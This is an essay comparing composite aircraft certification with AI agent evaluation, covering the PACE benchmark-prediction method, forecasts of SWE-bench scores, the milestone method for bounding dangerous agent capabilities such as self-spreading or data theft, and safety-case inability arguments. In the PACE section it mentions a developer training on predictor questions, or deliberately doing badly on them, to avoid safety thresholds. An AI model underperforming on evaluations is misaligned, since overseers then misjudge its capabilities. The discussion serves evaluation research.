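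Different kinds of damage can also make each other worse. Engineers often allow for damage with *knock-down factors*, which reduce the strength of sound material by a fixed proportion. If a wrinkle leaves 90% of the strength and a dent leaves 80%, multiplying the two gives 72%. This is correct only if the wrinkle weakens a dented part by the same proportion as an intact one. If the dent has started to separate the plies and the wrinkle helps the separation spread, the part might keep only 60% of its strength. A part sized for 72% would then break at 83% of the load it was meant to carry. Testing more specimens that each contain only one kind of damage cannot reveal this interaction.

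### Bonds that pass every strength test

Interfaces between parts are a particular problem, and adhesive bonds are the best example. Before gluing two cured composite parts together, workers must prepare the surfaces so that the adhesive bonds to them chemically. If they do this badly, or if the surfaces are contaminated, the adhesive may hold at first without being properly bonded.

The usual strength test for an adhesive is the *lap shear* test. A technician glues two overlapping strips together and pulls them in opposite directions along the joint. The FAA warns that this test does not reliably detect poor adhesion that appears only after long environmental exposure. Peel tests, which pull the parts away from each other starting at an edge, have proved more reliable. The FAA calls a joint a "weak bond" if it lacks chemical bonding and is loaded in peel, exposed to the environment for a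 long time, or both.

How the joint fails therefore matters more than the load it reaches. The FAA treats a result as unacceptable in every type of test if the adhesive comes cleanly off the surface. Even at a high load, this kind of failure shows that the bonding process was bad.

Testing the finished structure may not solve the problem either. For a bonded joint whose failure could destroy the aircraft, the rules allow a manufacturer to proof-test every production article to limit load. Suppose a joint needs 100 units of strength and leaves the factory with 130. It would pass, but if moisture then reduced its strength by six units a year, it would fall below the requirement after five years, and the proof test could not have predicted the loss.

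The rules allow two other options, and the FAA finds gaps in both. The manufacturer may show that the structure can carry limit load with part of the joint already open, and add design features that stop the opening from growing. This protects against an occasional bad patch, but not against a bad process that has weakened the same joints across the fleet. The manufacturer may instead inspect each joint without breaking it, but as of 2009 no inspection method had reliably detected weak bonds on a production scale.

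For this reason the FAA relies mostly on process control. Manufacturers must show that their materials and methods produce durable bonds, then control surface preparation, workshop cleanliness and the time before the parts are joined. If a bond fails in production because of poor adhesion, they must find the cause and isolate every part it could have affected. Weak bonds are a harder problem than wrinkles or combined loads because tests higher up the pyramid don't necessarily expose them. A full-scale test on a new airframe can miss a bond that will weaken with age, just as a coupon test on a new joint can, unless engineers have aged the bond first or measured separately how it ages.

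The problem persists in *sandwich* structures, which have two thin skins bonded to a light core. *Composite Initiatives Involving EASA* (Herman, Waite and colleagues, 2025) mentions several safety issues over past decades in which a skin came away from its core and the damage grew. In January 2025, EASA began a three-year, €1 million research project on safer sandwich designs.

### Two surprises at full size

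NASA's X-33 was an experimental vehicle that Lockheed Martin built to test reusable rocket technology. Its liquid hydrogen tank had four lobes with sandwich walls of carbon-fibre composite over a honeycomb core. On 3 November 1999, engineers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center filled the tank, pressurised it and applied mechanical loads. FlightGlobal reported that it withstood the flight loads. About 15 minutes after the engineers drained the tank, as it warmed up, the outer skin and core of one lobe suddenly came away from the inner skin, according to a NASA presentation (2012).

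NASA's *X-33 LH2 Tank Failure Investigation Findings* explains how the damage developed. Tiny cracks opened in the inner skin and let hydrogen into the honeycomb core, and pressure in the tank widened the cracks. Nitrogen, which surrounded the tank to prevent fire, also entered the core. In the extreme cold, gas in the core condensed, and the drop in pressure drew in more gas, a process called *cryopumping*. When the tank warmed, the liquid turned back into gas. By then the cracks had closed and trapped the gas, so the pressure pushed the wall apart.

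The wall failed where the bond between its skins and core was already weak. Aviation Week's *The X-33 composite liquid hydrogen tank failed* reports that the adhesive had only half its proper strength. NASA also found manufacturing defects in the failed area, including a piece of Teflon left beside a splice in the core.

NASASpaceflight's *X-33/VentureStar* (2006) reports that engineers had earlier built and tested a tank five feet long. It also claims that the designers ignored warnings that honeycomb walls would not work for pressurised liquid hydrogen. The account appeared years after the failure, and is less reliable on this than the investigation is on the cause. A small specimen could have shown that the skin cracked in the cold or that the bond was weak, but the full-size failure required cracks, trapped gas, a weak bond and a cycle of cooling and warming in the same wall.

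The second case is the wing-to-body join of the Boeing 787. By spring 2009 Boeing had completed the lower tiers of testing and was preparing for the first flight. A static test on a complete airframe then showed that the join was under more strain than Boeing's computer model had predicted. The problem was at the ends of the stiffeners on the wing's upper skin, where their load passes into the join. On 23 June Boeing postponed the flight to reinforce the area. It repeated the test on the reinforced structure in November, and the aircraft flew on 15 December.

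The error in this case was in the calculated load at one detail, not in the material. The margin of safety compares strength with load, and coupon tests cannot check the load.

Engineers who defend the pyramid can fairly count both cases as successes, because the large tests exposed the errors before flight. If tests at the top tier never produced surprises, there would be a good argument for no longer paying for them.

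The tank test found the error, but the lower tiers hadn't predicted it, even though they are also supposed to prevent early failures in the expensive tests. FlightGlobal reported at the time that replacing the X-33 tank would delay the vehicle's first flight by at least two years. The test could also easily have missed the failure. The tank passed the part that engineers would have considered the hardest and failed only afterwards, with the load off and the fuel gone, so they would have recorded a pass if they had stopped at the peak load.

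### Fewer coupons, more simulation?

CerTest proposes running fewer coupon tests and putting more effort into the middle of the pyramid. Manufacturers would test fewer but more realistic articles, use cameras to measure them over their whole surface, and correct detailed simulations with the results. The simulations would then cover untested loads and defects. The European project pAIramid has a related aim. According to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, it is using artificial intelligence to link virtual tests at different tiers, so that a change at one tier doesn't force a manufacturer to repeat much of the certification process.

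Not everyone would cut the same tests. CompositesWorld's *Aerocomposite material certification* reports a 2015 talk by D. Scott Norwood, an engineer at Lockheed Martin. In the company's database of its own past test programmes, coupon testing took the most time but cost the least, while airframe tests were the most expensive and fairly quick. Norwood considered computation ill-suited to certifying airframes at that stage, but thought it could make testing more selective, mainly in the middle tiers. He wanted to keep the coupon tests because all the later tests depend on them.

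CerTest would run fewer tests at the bottom of the pyramid and collect more data in the middle, while Norwood would do nearly the opposite. Both consider the present programmes too large. Norwood has a point about the inputs, since a simulation of a spar still needs measured laminate properties. But the failures in the previous pages came from structures too complicated for those properties to describe, which favours CerTest. If the largest errors come from joints, clamps and combined damage, one more well-measured panel would reduce uncertainty much more than a thousandth coupon. How far to shift testing towards the middle depends on how well a simulation predicts failure in a structure it wasn't calibrated on, and CerTest has so far published little evidence on this.

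Regulators have accepted the trend towards simulation but have kept physical tests. EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), a draft memorandum on large aeroplanes, observes that manufacturers increasingly rely on simulation and often do less physical testing. EASA responded by asking for closer attention to the quality of the simulations. The draft distinguishes *verification*, which checks that the software solves its equations correctly, from *validation*, which checks how well the model represents reality for its intended use. It treats calibration as separate from both. It also has a chapter on extrapolation and similarity, where a calibrated model is most likely to be used beyond the range in which it is reliable.

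The memorandum is not binding, and the established guidance is still based on the pyramid. EASA's *CS 25.601 General*, part of its material for large aeroplanes, expects suitable pyramids of tests and analysis to support new materials and processes, including the design values for more complex parts. CerTest has invited regulators to its workshops, and EASA and the FAA were both due to take part in one in August 2025. Herman and colleagues list a revision of the FAA circular, AC 20-107C, as work in progress and better knowledge of "structural scaling" as a hope for the future.

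They also describe a pyramid with a thin base that is already in use. Makers of large airliners typically generate their own material data, derive design values for each kind of detail, and use the full-scale test to check the computer model. Makers of small, unpressurised aeroplanes can take material data from a shared database and test only the most critical details. They do little to calibrate their analysis, so the regulator generally wants a full-scale test as proof of strength.

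## The view that benchmark scores predict agent performance

AI evaluators have no established equivalent of structural analysis, but they may not need one. They can test a group of models on cheap, isolated questions, test the same models as agents, and look for a statistical relationship between the results. If models that answer certain questions well also tend to do well as agents, evaluators can use a new model's answers to those questions to predict how it will score as an agent, even if nobody knows why the two are related.

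Predicting agent performance from benchmark scores works only if abilities tend to go together. If models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at programming and following instructions, a few underlying abilities account for most of the differences between models, and an evaluator can measure them with a modest number of questions. If these skills were unrelated, the evaluator would have to measure each one separately and then work out how an agent combines them.

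### A few underlying abilities

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured how strongly different abilities are correlated across models. They collected the scores of 77 *base models*, which have learned to continue text but not yet to follow instructions, on standard tests of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that capture the most variation between models. The first combination, roughly an average of all the tests, captured nearly 80% of the variation. A second, which emphasised mathematics and code, and a third, which mostly reflected programming, brought the total to about 97%.

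Treating these three combinations as a model's underlying abilities, *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃, they predicted its score on a harder task with an S-shaped curve:

score ≈ 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *a* + *b*₁*S*₁ + *b*₂*S*₂ + *b*₃*S*₃

The constants *a* and *b* come from fitting the curve to models with known scores. Because of the curve's shape, a weak model can improve for some time with little change in its score on the harder task, before that score climbs quickly and then levels off near 100%.

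For agents, they repeated the analysis on models trained to follow instructions, using two collections of multi-step tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard. They fitted the curve to the weaker 90% of models and used it to predict the scores of the top 10%. The predictions for GPT-4 and Claude 2 were accurate, although both scored well above every model used in the fit. Predicting strong models' scores from weak ones is a demanding test, and people worried about future systems need this kind of prediction. However, the test set contained only two models on AgentBench and one on AgentBoard, so a few lucky predictions could have produced the same result.

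### How PACE chooses 100 questions

Ruan and colleagues worked with average scores on whole benchmarks. Song, Sutawika and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, instead look for the individual questions that best predict an agent's score. They took 14 recent models, including several versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini, and 44,238 questions from 19 non-agentic benchmarks. They predicted scores on four agentic ones:

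- GAIA, which asks questions that require web browsing and other tools
- SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software faults to repair, much like the calendar example
- SWE-bench Multimodal, in which the fault reports include screenshots or diagrams
- SWT-Bench, where the agent writes a test that exposes a fault instead of repairing it

For each agentic benchmark, the procedure is as follows:

1. Set one model aside. The other 13 form the *calibration set*.
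2. For every question, calculate how closely the results of the 13 models match their ranking as agents. The questions with the closest match go on the first list.
3. Make a second list that also favours questions reflecting the main patterns of difference between models across the whole question bank. Together the two lists contain 100 questions.
4. Fit a regression to each list, which turns a model's answers into a predicted agentic score.
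5. Feed the answers of the model that was set aside into both regressions, take a weighted average of the two predictions, and compare it with the model's actual score.
6. Repeat the whole procedure, including the choice of questions, until each of the 14 models has had its turn.

A separate regression uses the differences between two models' answers to predict which would be the better agent.

In step 4, 13 known scores cannot determine 100 separate weights, so Song and colleagues compress the answers into fewer dimensions and penalise large weights. Each agentic score comes from at most a few hundred tasks, so it depends partly on luck. To allow for this, they redraw the tasks at random 300 times to get slightly different scores for each model, and fit the regression to all of them.

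Setting a model aside is essential because, with so many questions and so few models, some questions will match the agentic ranking by chance. Thirteen models can answer a question in 2¹³, or 8,192, different patterns of right and wrong. Suppose they answered all 44,238 questions by tossing coins. Each pattern would occur about 5.4 times on average, and 24 of the patterns perfectly separate the stronger agents from the weaker ones, with either group answering correctly. About 130 questions would therefore match the ranking perfectly, more than enough to fill the list, but none would help predict the fourteenth model's performance.

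As with the plate with a hole, the error that matters is the one on cases not used for fitting. *Lasso*, a standard method that chooses questions and sets their weights in one step, had an average error of 0.51 percentage points on the models used to fit it, but 5.69 points on models not used to fit it. PACE's error rose only from 2.88 to 3.80 points.

### How good the predictions are

The results for the models set aside are:

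| Agentic benchmark | Average error (percentage points) | Rank correlation | Pairs of models ordered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 5.77 | 0.79 | 83% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2.09 | 0.67 | 79% |
| SWE-bench Multimodal | 2.23 | 0.89 | 85% |
| SWT-Bench | 5.12 | 0.89 | 90% |
| Average | 3.80 | 0.81 | 84% |

A rank correlation of 1 means the predicted order of the models is exactly right, and 0 means it is unrelated to the real order. Fourteen models make 91 pairs, so a prediction with 84% accuracy puts about 14 of them in the wrong order.

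The predictions are also cheap. At the prices Song and colleagues estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a full run of SWE-bench Verified costs about $595, while 100 isolated questions cost a dollar or two. Even 25 questions predict nearly as well, with an average error of 4.02 points and a rank correlation of 0.83, as one would expect if the questions mostly measure the same few abilities.

Whether an error of 3.80 points is small depends on how far apart the models' scores are. If 14 agents all scored between 70% and 76%, guessing 73% for every one would never be wrong by more than three points. Song and colleagues don't report how well guessing the average would do, but their appendices show that on SWE-bench Verified, Lasso had a rank correlation of only 0.15, so its predictions barely reflected which models were better. Its average error was still only 2.82 points, against 2.09 for PACE. Most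 of PACE's apparent accuracy on this benchmark therefore comes from the models having similar scores.

Other results support this. gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026), a blog post written by an AI model, lists the scores of models tested with one very simple scaffold. The top five, all in PACE's set of 14, scored between 74.2% and 76.8%. Treating the 500 tasks as a random sample gives a score of 75% a standard error of about two points, so the benchmark itself is barely precise enough to distinguish these models.

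The other three benchmarks are more favourable to PACE. With its heaviest penalty, Lasso had an average error of 7.49 points across the four benchmarks and a rank correlation of zero, probably because it predicted nearly the same score for every model. If so, PACE's average error of 3.80 points is about half the error of guessing the average. That is a real improvement, but 3.80 points is less impressive against this baseline than on its own.

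The rank correlations are also uncertain. Song and colleagues give no error bars, but with 14 models, the usual approximation gives a range of about 0.2 to 0.9 for a correlation of 0.67. When they did not redraw the tasks, the correlation for SWE-bench Verified fell to 0.39.

### Visual puzzles that predict software repair

SWE-bench Verified contains only text and code, yet 65 of the 100 questions chosen to predict it count as multimodal, meaning the model must interpret an image. Most come from a set of visual puzzles and a set of questions about web pages. Only 7 of the 100 test code generation. Just 25 multimodal questions were chosen to predict SWE-bench Multimodal, where the bug reports do contain images.

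Song and colleagues explain that the visual questions best distinguish the leading models, while nearly all of these models can already answer the coding questions. This is a good reason to use visual questions as predictors, because a question that every model gets right cannot help rank them, however relevant it is to the task.

But it is a bad reason to treat the chosen questions as a description of what the task requires, as Song and colleagues do when they present the mix of questions as evidence of the skills that each agentic benchmark demands. A model that couldn't write code would fail every task in SWE-bench Verified, but one could hardly tell this from the mix of questions. The selection rule also ignores the direction of the relationship, so it can choose a question that better agents tend to get wrong. Song and colleagues warn that the weights may be unreliable for individual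 questions and are better read in aggregate.

Scores on the visual questions most likely predict software repair because the two abilities have a common cause. A developer with more computing power, better data and better researchers will probably produce a model that is better at both. Similarly, the quality of an aircraft manufacturer's cabin doors might predict the strength of its wings. This prediction could be quite accurate across 14 manufacturers and still fail for one that spent its whole budget on doors.

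PACE has a stated rule for getting from small tests to a large one, but it is composition only in a loose sense, because the small tests needn't measure anything that the agent does. This is an important difference from the building-block approach, where the coupons and the wing share the same laminate.

### Models unlike the calibration set

A statistical relationship of this kind is most reliable for models similar to the ones used to find it. Eleven of PACE's 14 models shared a developer with at least one other model in the set. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both available for calibration when PACE predicted the performance of Claude Opus 4.6. The test therefore shows that PACE can predict the performance of another model of the same generation, often a closely related one, but not that it would work on next year's models. Song and colleagues warn that the error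 may grow for a new architecture or training method. They recommend refreshing the calibration set regularly, which means continuing to run the expensive agentic benchmarks on some models.

All 14 agents also used the same scaffold, OpenHands. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* found that GPT models scored from 4 to 25 points higher with one scaffold than with another. PACE puts its questions to the model alone, so its prediction stays the same when the scaffold changes, unless someone recalibrates it.

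Changes in training can also break the relationship between benchmark scores and agent performance. *Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (Qin, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed a single base model through its training. Base models don't normally work in a scaffold because they haven't learned to follow instructions, so the researchers presented each task as a log of an agent's work, with the first three steps filled in, and let the model continue it. They compared its success rate on SWE-bench Verified with its average score on conventional tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code.

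The table gives the change over roughly the last third of each training stage, in percentage points.

| Training stage | Change in conventional average | Change in agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1: general text | +0.25 | +2.23 |
| 2: higher-quality text, with questions and instructions | +2.31 | +0.73 |
| 3: adds records of agents at work | +0.09 | +4.35 |
| 4: longer texts | −0.13 | +1.10 |

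The conventional average rose in the second stage, when the agent hardly improved, and hardly moved in the third, when the agent improved by more than four points. An evaluator who relied on the average would have expected the agent to improve in the second stage instead of the third.

This bears on PACE because Song and colleagues suggest using it to monitor models during training. It doesn't test PACE directly, since Qin and colleagues averaged scores over whole benchmarks, and PACE might have found individual questions that tracked the agent's performance better. But it shows that a relationship across many finished models need not hold between successive versions of one model. Developers can train specifically for agentic work, and if some do this more than others, models that give the same answers to isolated questions will have different agentic scores.

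### A forecast that came due

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) makes one of the few predictions of this kind that can be checked against later events. Early in 2025, it forecast how well agents would do on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026. It first extrapolated the best models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. It then converted the extrapolated rating into an agentic score with an S-shaped curve fitted to existing models. In tests on past data for ordinary benchmarks, this method predicted scores better than extrapolating them directly from release dates.

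They made two forecasts. The "low-elicitation" forecast assumed a simple scaffold with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor. The "high-elicitation" forecast was for the best publicly known agents, whose scaffolds are often tuned to the benchmark. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% in their simple scaffold and 62% in the best public one.

| Forecast for SWE-bench Verified | Predicted | What happened |
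|---|---|---|
| Best agents, January 2026 | 87% | 80.9% |
| Simple scaffold, January 2026 | 54% | 76.8% |
| Best agents reach 90% | March 2026 | April 2026 |
| Simple scaffold reaches 90% | January 2028 | By September 2026 |

The figure for the best agents is the score Anthropic reported for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, according to There's AI For That's *SWE-bench Verified*, a list of published results. The forecast was about six points too high, but its date for reaching 90% was nearly right. insidejob's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), an unofficial list, lists Claude Mythos Preview at 93.9% in April 2026, well within the range that Pimpale and colleagues gave.

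The forecast for simple scaffolds was much too low. SWE-bench's "Bash Only" comparison, which gives every model a command line and a minimal loop, is the closest match to the forecast's set-up. In February 2026, the software developer Simon Willison reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was first in this comparison at 76.8%, almost 23 points above the forecast. By 1 September, according to Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), Claude Opus 5 had reached 97% with the same kind of scaffold, at least 16 months before the date forecast for 90%.

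The comparison isn't perfect, because Pimpale and colleagues never repeated the test with their own scaffold. They also called this forecast conservative and warned that it left out the new models that spend more computation on reasoning before they answer. The leading models in the Bash Only comparison were of that type. This explains the miss, but it is also the weakness of the method, which used a curve from one kind of model to predict the performance of a different kind in 2026.

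The two forecasts differed by 33 points, while the actual results differed by only about four. Pimpale and colleagues had in effect assumed that a model would still need an elaborate scaffold to do its best, which was much less true on this benchmark by 2026. Part of the error may also have come from the first step, if ratings rose faster than expected. We cannot tell how much each contributed by comparing only the final number.

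### Ranking models and predicting behaviour

For some purposes a rough ranking is enough. Suppose a developer has 20 candidate models and wants the best one for software repair. Running SWE-bench Verified on all of them would cost about $11,900 at the price above. Screening them with 100 questions each and fully testing the best five would cost about $3,000. A screening error that swaps the sixth and seventh candidates does little harm, and the full test corrects any mistakes among the top five. Song and colleagues propose using PACE to decide which models deserve an expensive evaluation. A customer choosing between models for a routine task could use it similarly.

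Rankings also tend to stay similar under changes that alter the scores. Qin and colleagues tested six base models on SWE-bench Verified with two scaffolds, and the two rankings had a correlation of about 0.89. One model's score nevertheless rose from 22% to 33% between scaffolds. The choice of scaffold made little difference to which models ranked highest, but that model's score with one scaffold would have been a poor prediction of its score with the other.

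Decisions that depend on a threshold are harder. If a company had promised extra safeguards for any model that scored above 70% on GAIA, a prediction of 68% would not establish whether the model needed them, because the average error there is nearly six points. The company would also have a reason to train its model on the 100 questions, or to avoid doing well on them. Song and colleagues recognise the risk of gaming and suggest keeping the questions secret or changing them often. The risk is greater when the questions have little to do with the task, since practising visual puzzles could raise the predicted score without making the agent better at repairing software.

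Even a perfect prediction of the score would leave out much of what a user needs to know. Qin and colleagues compared two base models, from the Qwen and MiMo families, on the same 100 software faults, with three attempts at each. Qwen repaired 33% and MiMo 42%, but they failed in different ways. MiMo submitted no repair in 34% of its attempts, often after searching the code repeatedly without changing anything. Qwen submitted none in 24%, but most of the repairs it submitted were wrong, and 44 of its failed repairs broke something that had worked before, compared with 20 of MiMo's. A user who checks every repair might accept either model, but one who installs repairs automatically has a strong reason to prefer MiMo, because it more often submits nothing instead of a faulty repair.

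## The view that tests of single steps can bound a whole task

A company deciding whether to release a model may need only an upper limit on the chance that an agent built on it could do something harmful, such as steal data on its own. Suppose the theft requires the agent to break into a network, find the machine that holds the files, and copy them out without setting off an alarm. An agent that never gets into the network won't copy the files, however good it is at the other two steps.

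Tests of single steps might therefore support a safety claim even if they can't predict a score. They must measure steps that the agent has to take, so the visual puzzles that PACE found useful wouldn't help. The agent can't complete the task more often than it passes the hardest required step, and it usually completes the task much less often because it has to pass the other steps too.

### Multiplying the milestones

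In 2024 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind turned this rule into the *milestone method*, which they applied to tasks that an agent might have to perform to spread by itself. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, describe the procedure:

1. Divide the task into milestones that the agent must reach in a fixed order.
2. For each milestone, prepare a starting state in which all the earlier ones are already complete, for example by using a solution written by a human.
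3. Run the agent several times from each state and record how often it reaches the next milestone.
4. Multiply the success rates.

In symbols, where *p*₂ is the success rate at the second milestone once the agent has passed the first, and so on:

chance of completing the task = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ

The multiplication is exact if every successful run passes through all the milestones in order, and if the prepared states are like the ones the agent would reach by itself.

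The method is most useful when complete successes are too rare to count. Suppose an agent passes each of four milestones 10% of the time, and so completes the task once in 10,000 runs. An evaluator who ran the whole task 100 times would have a 99% chance of seeing no successes, and couldn't distinguish this agent from one that succeeds once in a million runs. But 100 runs from each prepared state would produce about ten successes at each milestone, enough for a rough estimate of each rate.

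Højmark and colleagues prove that splitting a task this way never makes the estimate noisier, provided the milestones are necessary. With *N* runs per milestone, the estimate's relative variance (its variance divided by the square of the true rate) is roughly the sum of (1/*p* − 1) over the milestones, divided by *N*. With *N* runs of the whole task, it is (1/*P* − 1) ÷ *N*, where *P* is the chance of completing the task. In the example, these are 36/*N* and 9,999/*N*. With 100 runs, the typical error is about 60% of the true rate using milestones and ten times the true rate without them.

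The method can give an upper limit even when the agent never succeeds at any milestone. On a four-milestone task called "Implement paper", Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra each failed all ten unaided runs at every milestone. Phuong and colleagues started by assuming that all success rates were equally likely at each milestone, and calculated an upper limit of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance of completing the whole task in one run. Ten failed runs of the whole task would have been consistent with a success rate of around 30%.

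### Right answers by other routes

To test how accurate such estimates are, Højmark and colleagues applied the method to ten tasks that were easy enough for the agent to complete often. They chose tasks in which each step depends on the result of the one before, which should suit the method. In one, the agent searches through a series of folders and solves the puzzle in each to find the next. GPT-4o attempted six of the tasks, and the weaker GPT-3.5 attempted the other four. Each task had between two and eight milestones.

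They ran each whole task and each milestone 100 times. They started each later milestone from a randomly chosen run in which the agent had passed the earlier ones, rather than from a human-written solution. They graded the runs of the whole task in two ways. Strict grading required the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end, while outcome grading required only the right final answer.

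| Task | Milestone estimate | Upper limit (97.5%) | Complete runs, strict grading | Complete runs, final answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify a program twice | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% | 3% |
| Debug a program | 36.4% | 45.2% | 30% | 40% |
| Marathon pace to the Moon | 17.6% | 23.2% | 20% | 25% |
| Collatz sequence | 66.6% | 75.3% | 72% | 76% |
| Secret Santa puzzle | 31.7% | 39.8% | 38% | 48% |
| Scavenger hunt in folders | 39.2% | 47.7% | 46% | 79% |
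| Food sales | 76.9% | 84.4% | 73% | 95% |
| Fibonacci square | 24.8% | 32.8% | 27% | 29% |
| Freon volume | 55.6% | 64.9% | 58% | 91% |
| Repeated doubling | 95.2% | 96.6% | 96% | 96% |

Under strict grading, the milestone estimates were good, and only the first task's success rate exceeded its upper limit. When only the final answer counted, seven of the ten tasks exceeded their limits. Chance could explain two of these, the marathon and Collatz tasks, because their excesses were small and a 25% success rate measured over 100 runs is uncertain by about four percentage points either way. The scavenger hunt and the freon task exceeded their limits by more than 25 points.

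The milestone estimates average 44%, the strict results 46%, and the outcome results 58%, so nearly all of the estimates' shortfall comes from the difference between the two ways of grading the same runs. In the freon task, for example, 33 of the 100 runs reached the right answer without passing every milestone as prescribed. Some of those runs may have followed the intended route and only misreported an intermediate answer, but an evaluator using milestones would still have counted them as failures.

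Højmark and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for realistic tasks, because these usually have more solutions. An agent that must fix several bugs in a large program can often start with any of them. Even the milestone in the calendar example is doubtful, since a good agent might spot and fix the mistake in the date code without first writing a test that triggers the crash.

Evaluators who underestimate a dangerous capability may release an agent that they should have held back, whereas engineers who underestimate the strength of a plate with a hole end up with a wing that is safe but slightly too heavy. The method can also overestimate capability, which leads to unnecessary caution. If an expert has prepared the starting state, the agent may inherit tidy files and clear notes that it would not have produced itself, and so pass the next milestone more often than it would in use. Evaluators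 can't rely on the two errors cancelling, because they have different causes and vary from task to task.

Phuong and colleagues' second method for steps the agent couldn't pass, *expert best-of-N*, erred much further in the unsafe direction. The model produces several next actions, and software sorts them by how likely the model was to choose them. A human expert takes the first one that would make progress. If that is number *i* on the list, the evaluator multiplies the estimated chance of success by 1 ÷ (*i*(*i* + 1)), so the estimate halves at every step even if the model's first choice is right. In the doubling task, which GPT-3.5 completed 96% of the time, this method gave 0.4%, the result of eight halvings.

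### What a failed attempt erases

An agent that fails can usually try again, so a limit on the risk from one run doesn't limit the risk from a thousand. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out how fast the risk grows with the number of attempts in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*. They find that the rate depends mainly on how much progress the agent loses when it fails.

Suppose a task has *k* steps, each with a small chance *p* of success, and an agent can make *B* attempts, where an attempt is one try at one step. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it needs *k* successes in a row to finish. Such a streak could start at about *B* points, each with a chance of *p*ᵏ, so the risk that the agent finishes the task is about *Bp*ᵏ. If the agent keeps all its progress, the successes can fall anywhere among the *B* attempts. There are about *B*ᵏ ÷ *k*! ways to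 place them, so the risk is about (*Bp*)ᵏ ÷ *k*!. This second formula works only while *Bp* is well below 1.

The table applies their model to four steps and 100 attempts. In the middle row, the agent has one checkpoint, halfway through the task, and returns to it if it fails later.

| What a failure erases | Risk if each step succeeds 1 time in 1,000 | Risk if each step succeeds 1 time in 10 |
|---|---|---|
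| All progress | 1 in 10 billion | 0.9% |
| Progress since the last checkpoint | 5 in a billion | 23% |
| Nothing | 4 in a million | 99% |

In the last column, the agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting through all four steps without a failure, but it is almost certain to finish within 100 attempts if it keeps its progress. Software agents often keep much of their progress, because files stay on the disk and a stolen password works until someone changes it. A failure is more likely to erase all progress when it sets off an alarm and a defender shuts the agent out.

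Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the forty failures on "Implement paper". If the agent had the same chance *p* of passing every milestone, the probability of forty failures in a row would be (1 − *p*)⁴⁰, which falls to 2.5% when *p* is 8.8%. Among pass rates that keep forty failures at least this likely, equal rates give the highest chance of four successes in a row, so that chance is at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

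An agent that loses all its progress when it fails could start a streak at 166 points within 169 attempts, so its risk stays just below 1%. A computer search that accounts for the attempts wasted on failed streaks extends this to 185 attempts. An agent that keeps its progress, however, has a risk of up to 0.8% after ten attempts and up to 1.2% after eleven. The same forty failures therefore support a 1% limit for 169 attempts if the agent loses its progress, but for only ten if it keeps it, both with 97.5% confidence.

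More testing helps much less when the agent keeps its progress after a failure. To keep the risk below 1 in 10,000 over a million attempts at a four-step task, an evaluator would need to see about 1,200 failed tests and no successes if the agent always has to start over, and about 16 million if it never does. The number of tests needed grows with the fourth root of the number of attempts in the first case, and in direct proportion to it in the second.

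Evaluators can at least put their tests where they are most useful. If the agent would almost certainly pass a stretch of the task by retrying, further tests of that stretch add very little information about the risk. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues prove that, when the risk is small, the most efficient plan divides nearly all the tests equally among the milestones in stretches that remain hard.

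### The assumptions behind the bound

These limits apply to a real agent only if three things are true, and testing the milestones doesn't check any of them.

The agent must have no other way to finish, so it can't skip a milestone, take a different route, or keep progress that counts as lost in the model. This condition is demanding, since alternative routes caused most of the underestimation in the experiments by Højmark and colleagues.

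The prepared states must also be at least as favourable as the ones the agent reaches in use (the *transport assumption*). This has to hold after every possible history of successes and failures, including anything the agent has stored in memory. An agent that learns from its first 20 failures at a step and succeeds on the 21st would violate the assumption, because an evaluator who resets the memory before each run would never see the improvement. A later section examines the evidence on how often steps succeed in context.

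Finally, the steps must not share a hidden cause that makes them succeed together. Suppose 1% of company networks have a badly configured server, and an agent can both get in and copy the files on those networks but can do neither anywhere else. An evaluator who tests each step on a new random network for every run will measure a 1% success rate for each. Multiplying these rates gives 1 in 10,000, but the agent completes both steps on 1 network in 100, because once it gets in, it is certain to copy the files too.

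Composite engineers make a similar mistake when they multiply the knock-down factors for a wrinkle and a dent that make each other worse. For rare events, the error can be much larger. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Bishop and Povyakalo on software with several components, which shows that if failures may depend on one another in any way, testing the parts can have no advantage over testing the whole. By that reasoning, almost all of the method's apparent power comes from assuming that multiplication is valid. Without that assumption, forty failures spread over four milestones would show only that a complete run succeeds less than about 9% of the time, compared with 1 in 16,600 with it.

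An evaluator could reduce the problem by testing several steps on the same network and checking whether the successes cluster. This requires runs that cover more than one step, and the evaluator may need a great many runs if successes are rare.

### Inability arguments in safety cases

Developers can use evidence of this kind in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The aviation and nuclear industries already rely on safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes one type, the *inability argument*, in which a developer claims that an AI system poses no unacceptable risk because it couldn't cause serious harm even if it tried.

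Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, show what an inability argument about cyberattacks might look like. They worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute (AISI). Their template starts with the claim that a model creates no unacceptable cyber risk, and breaks it down until each part is specific enough to test:

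- **Kinds of attack.** The developer tests for known kinds of attack. For new kinds, which nobody can test for in advance, it promises to monitor the model after release and to respond quickly.
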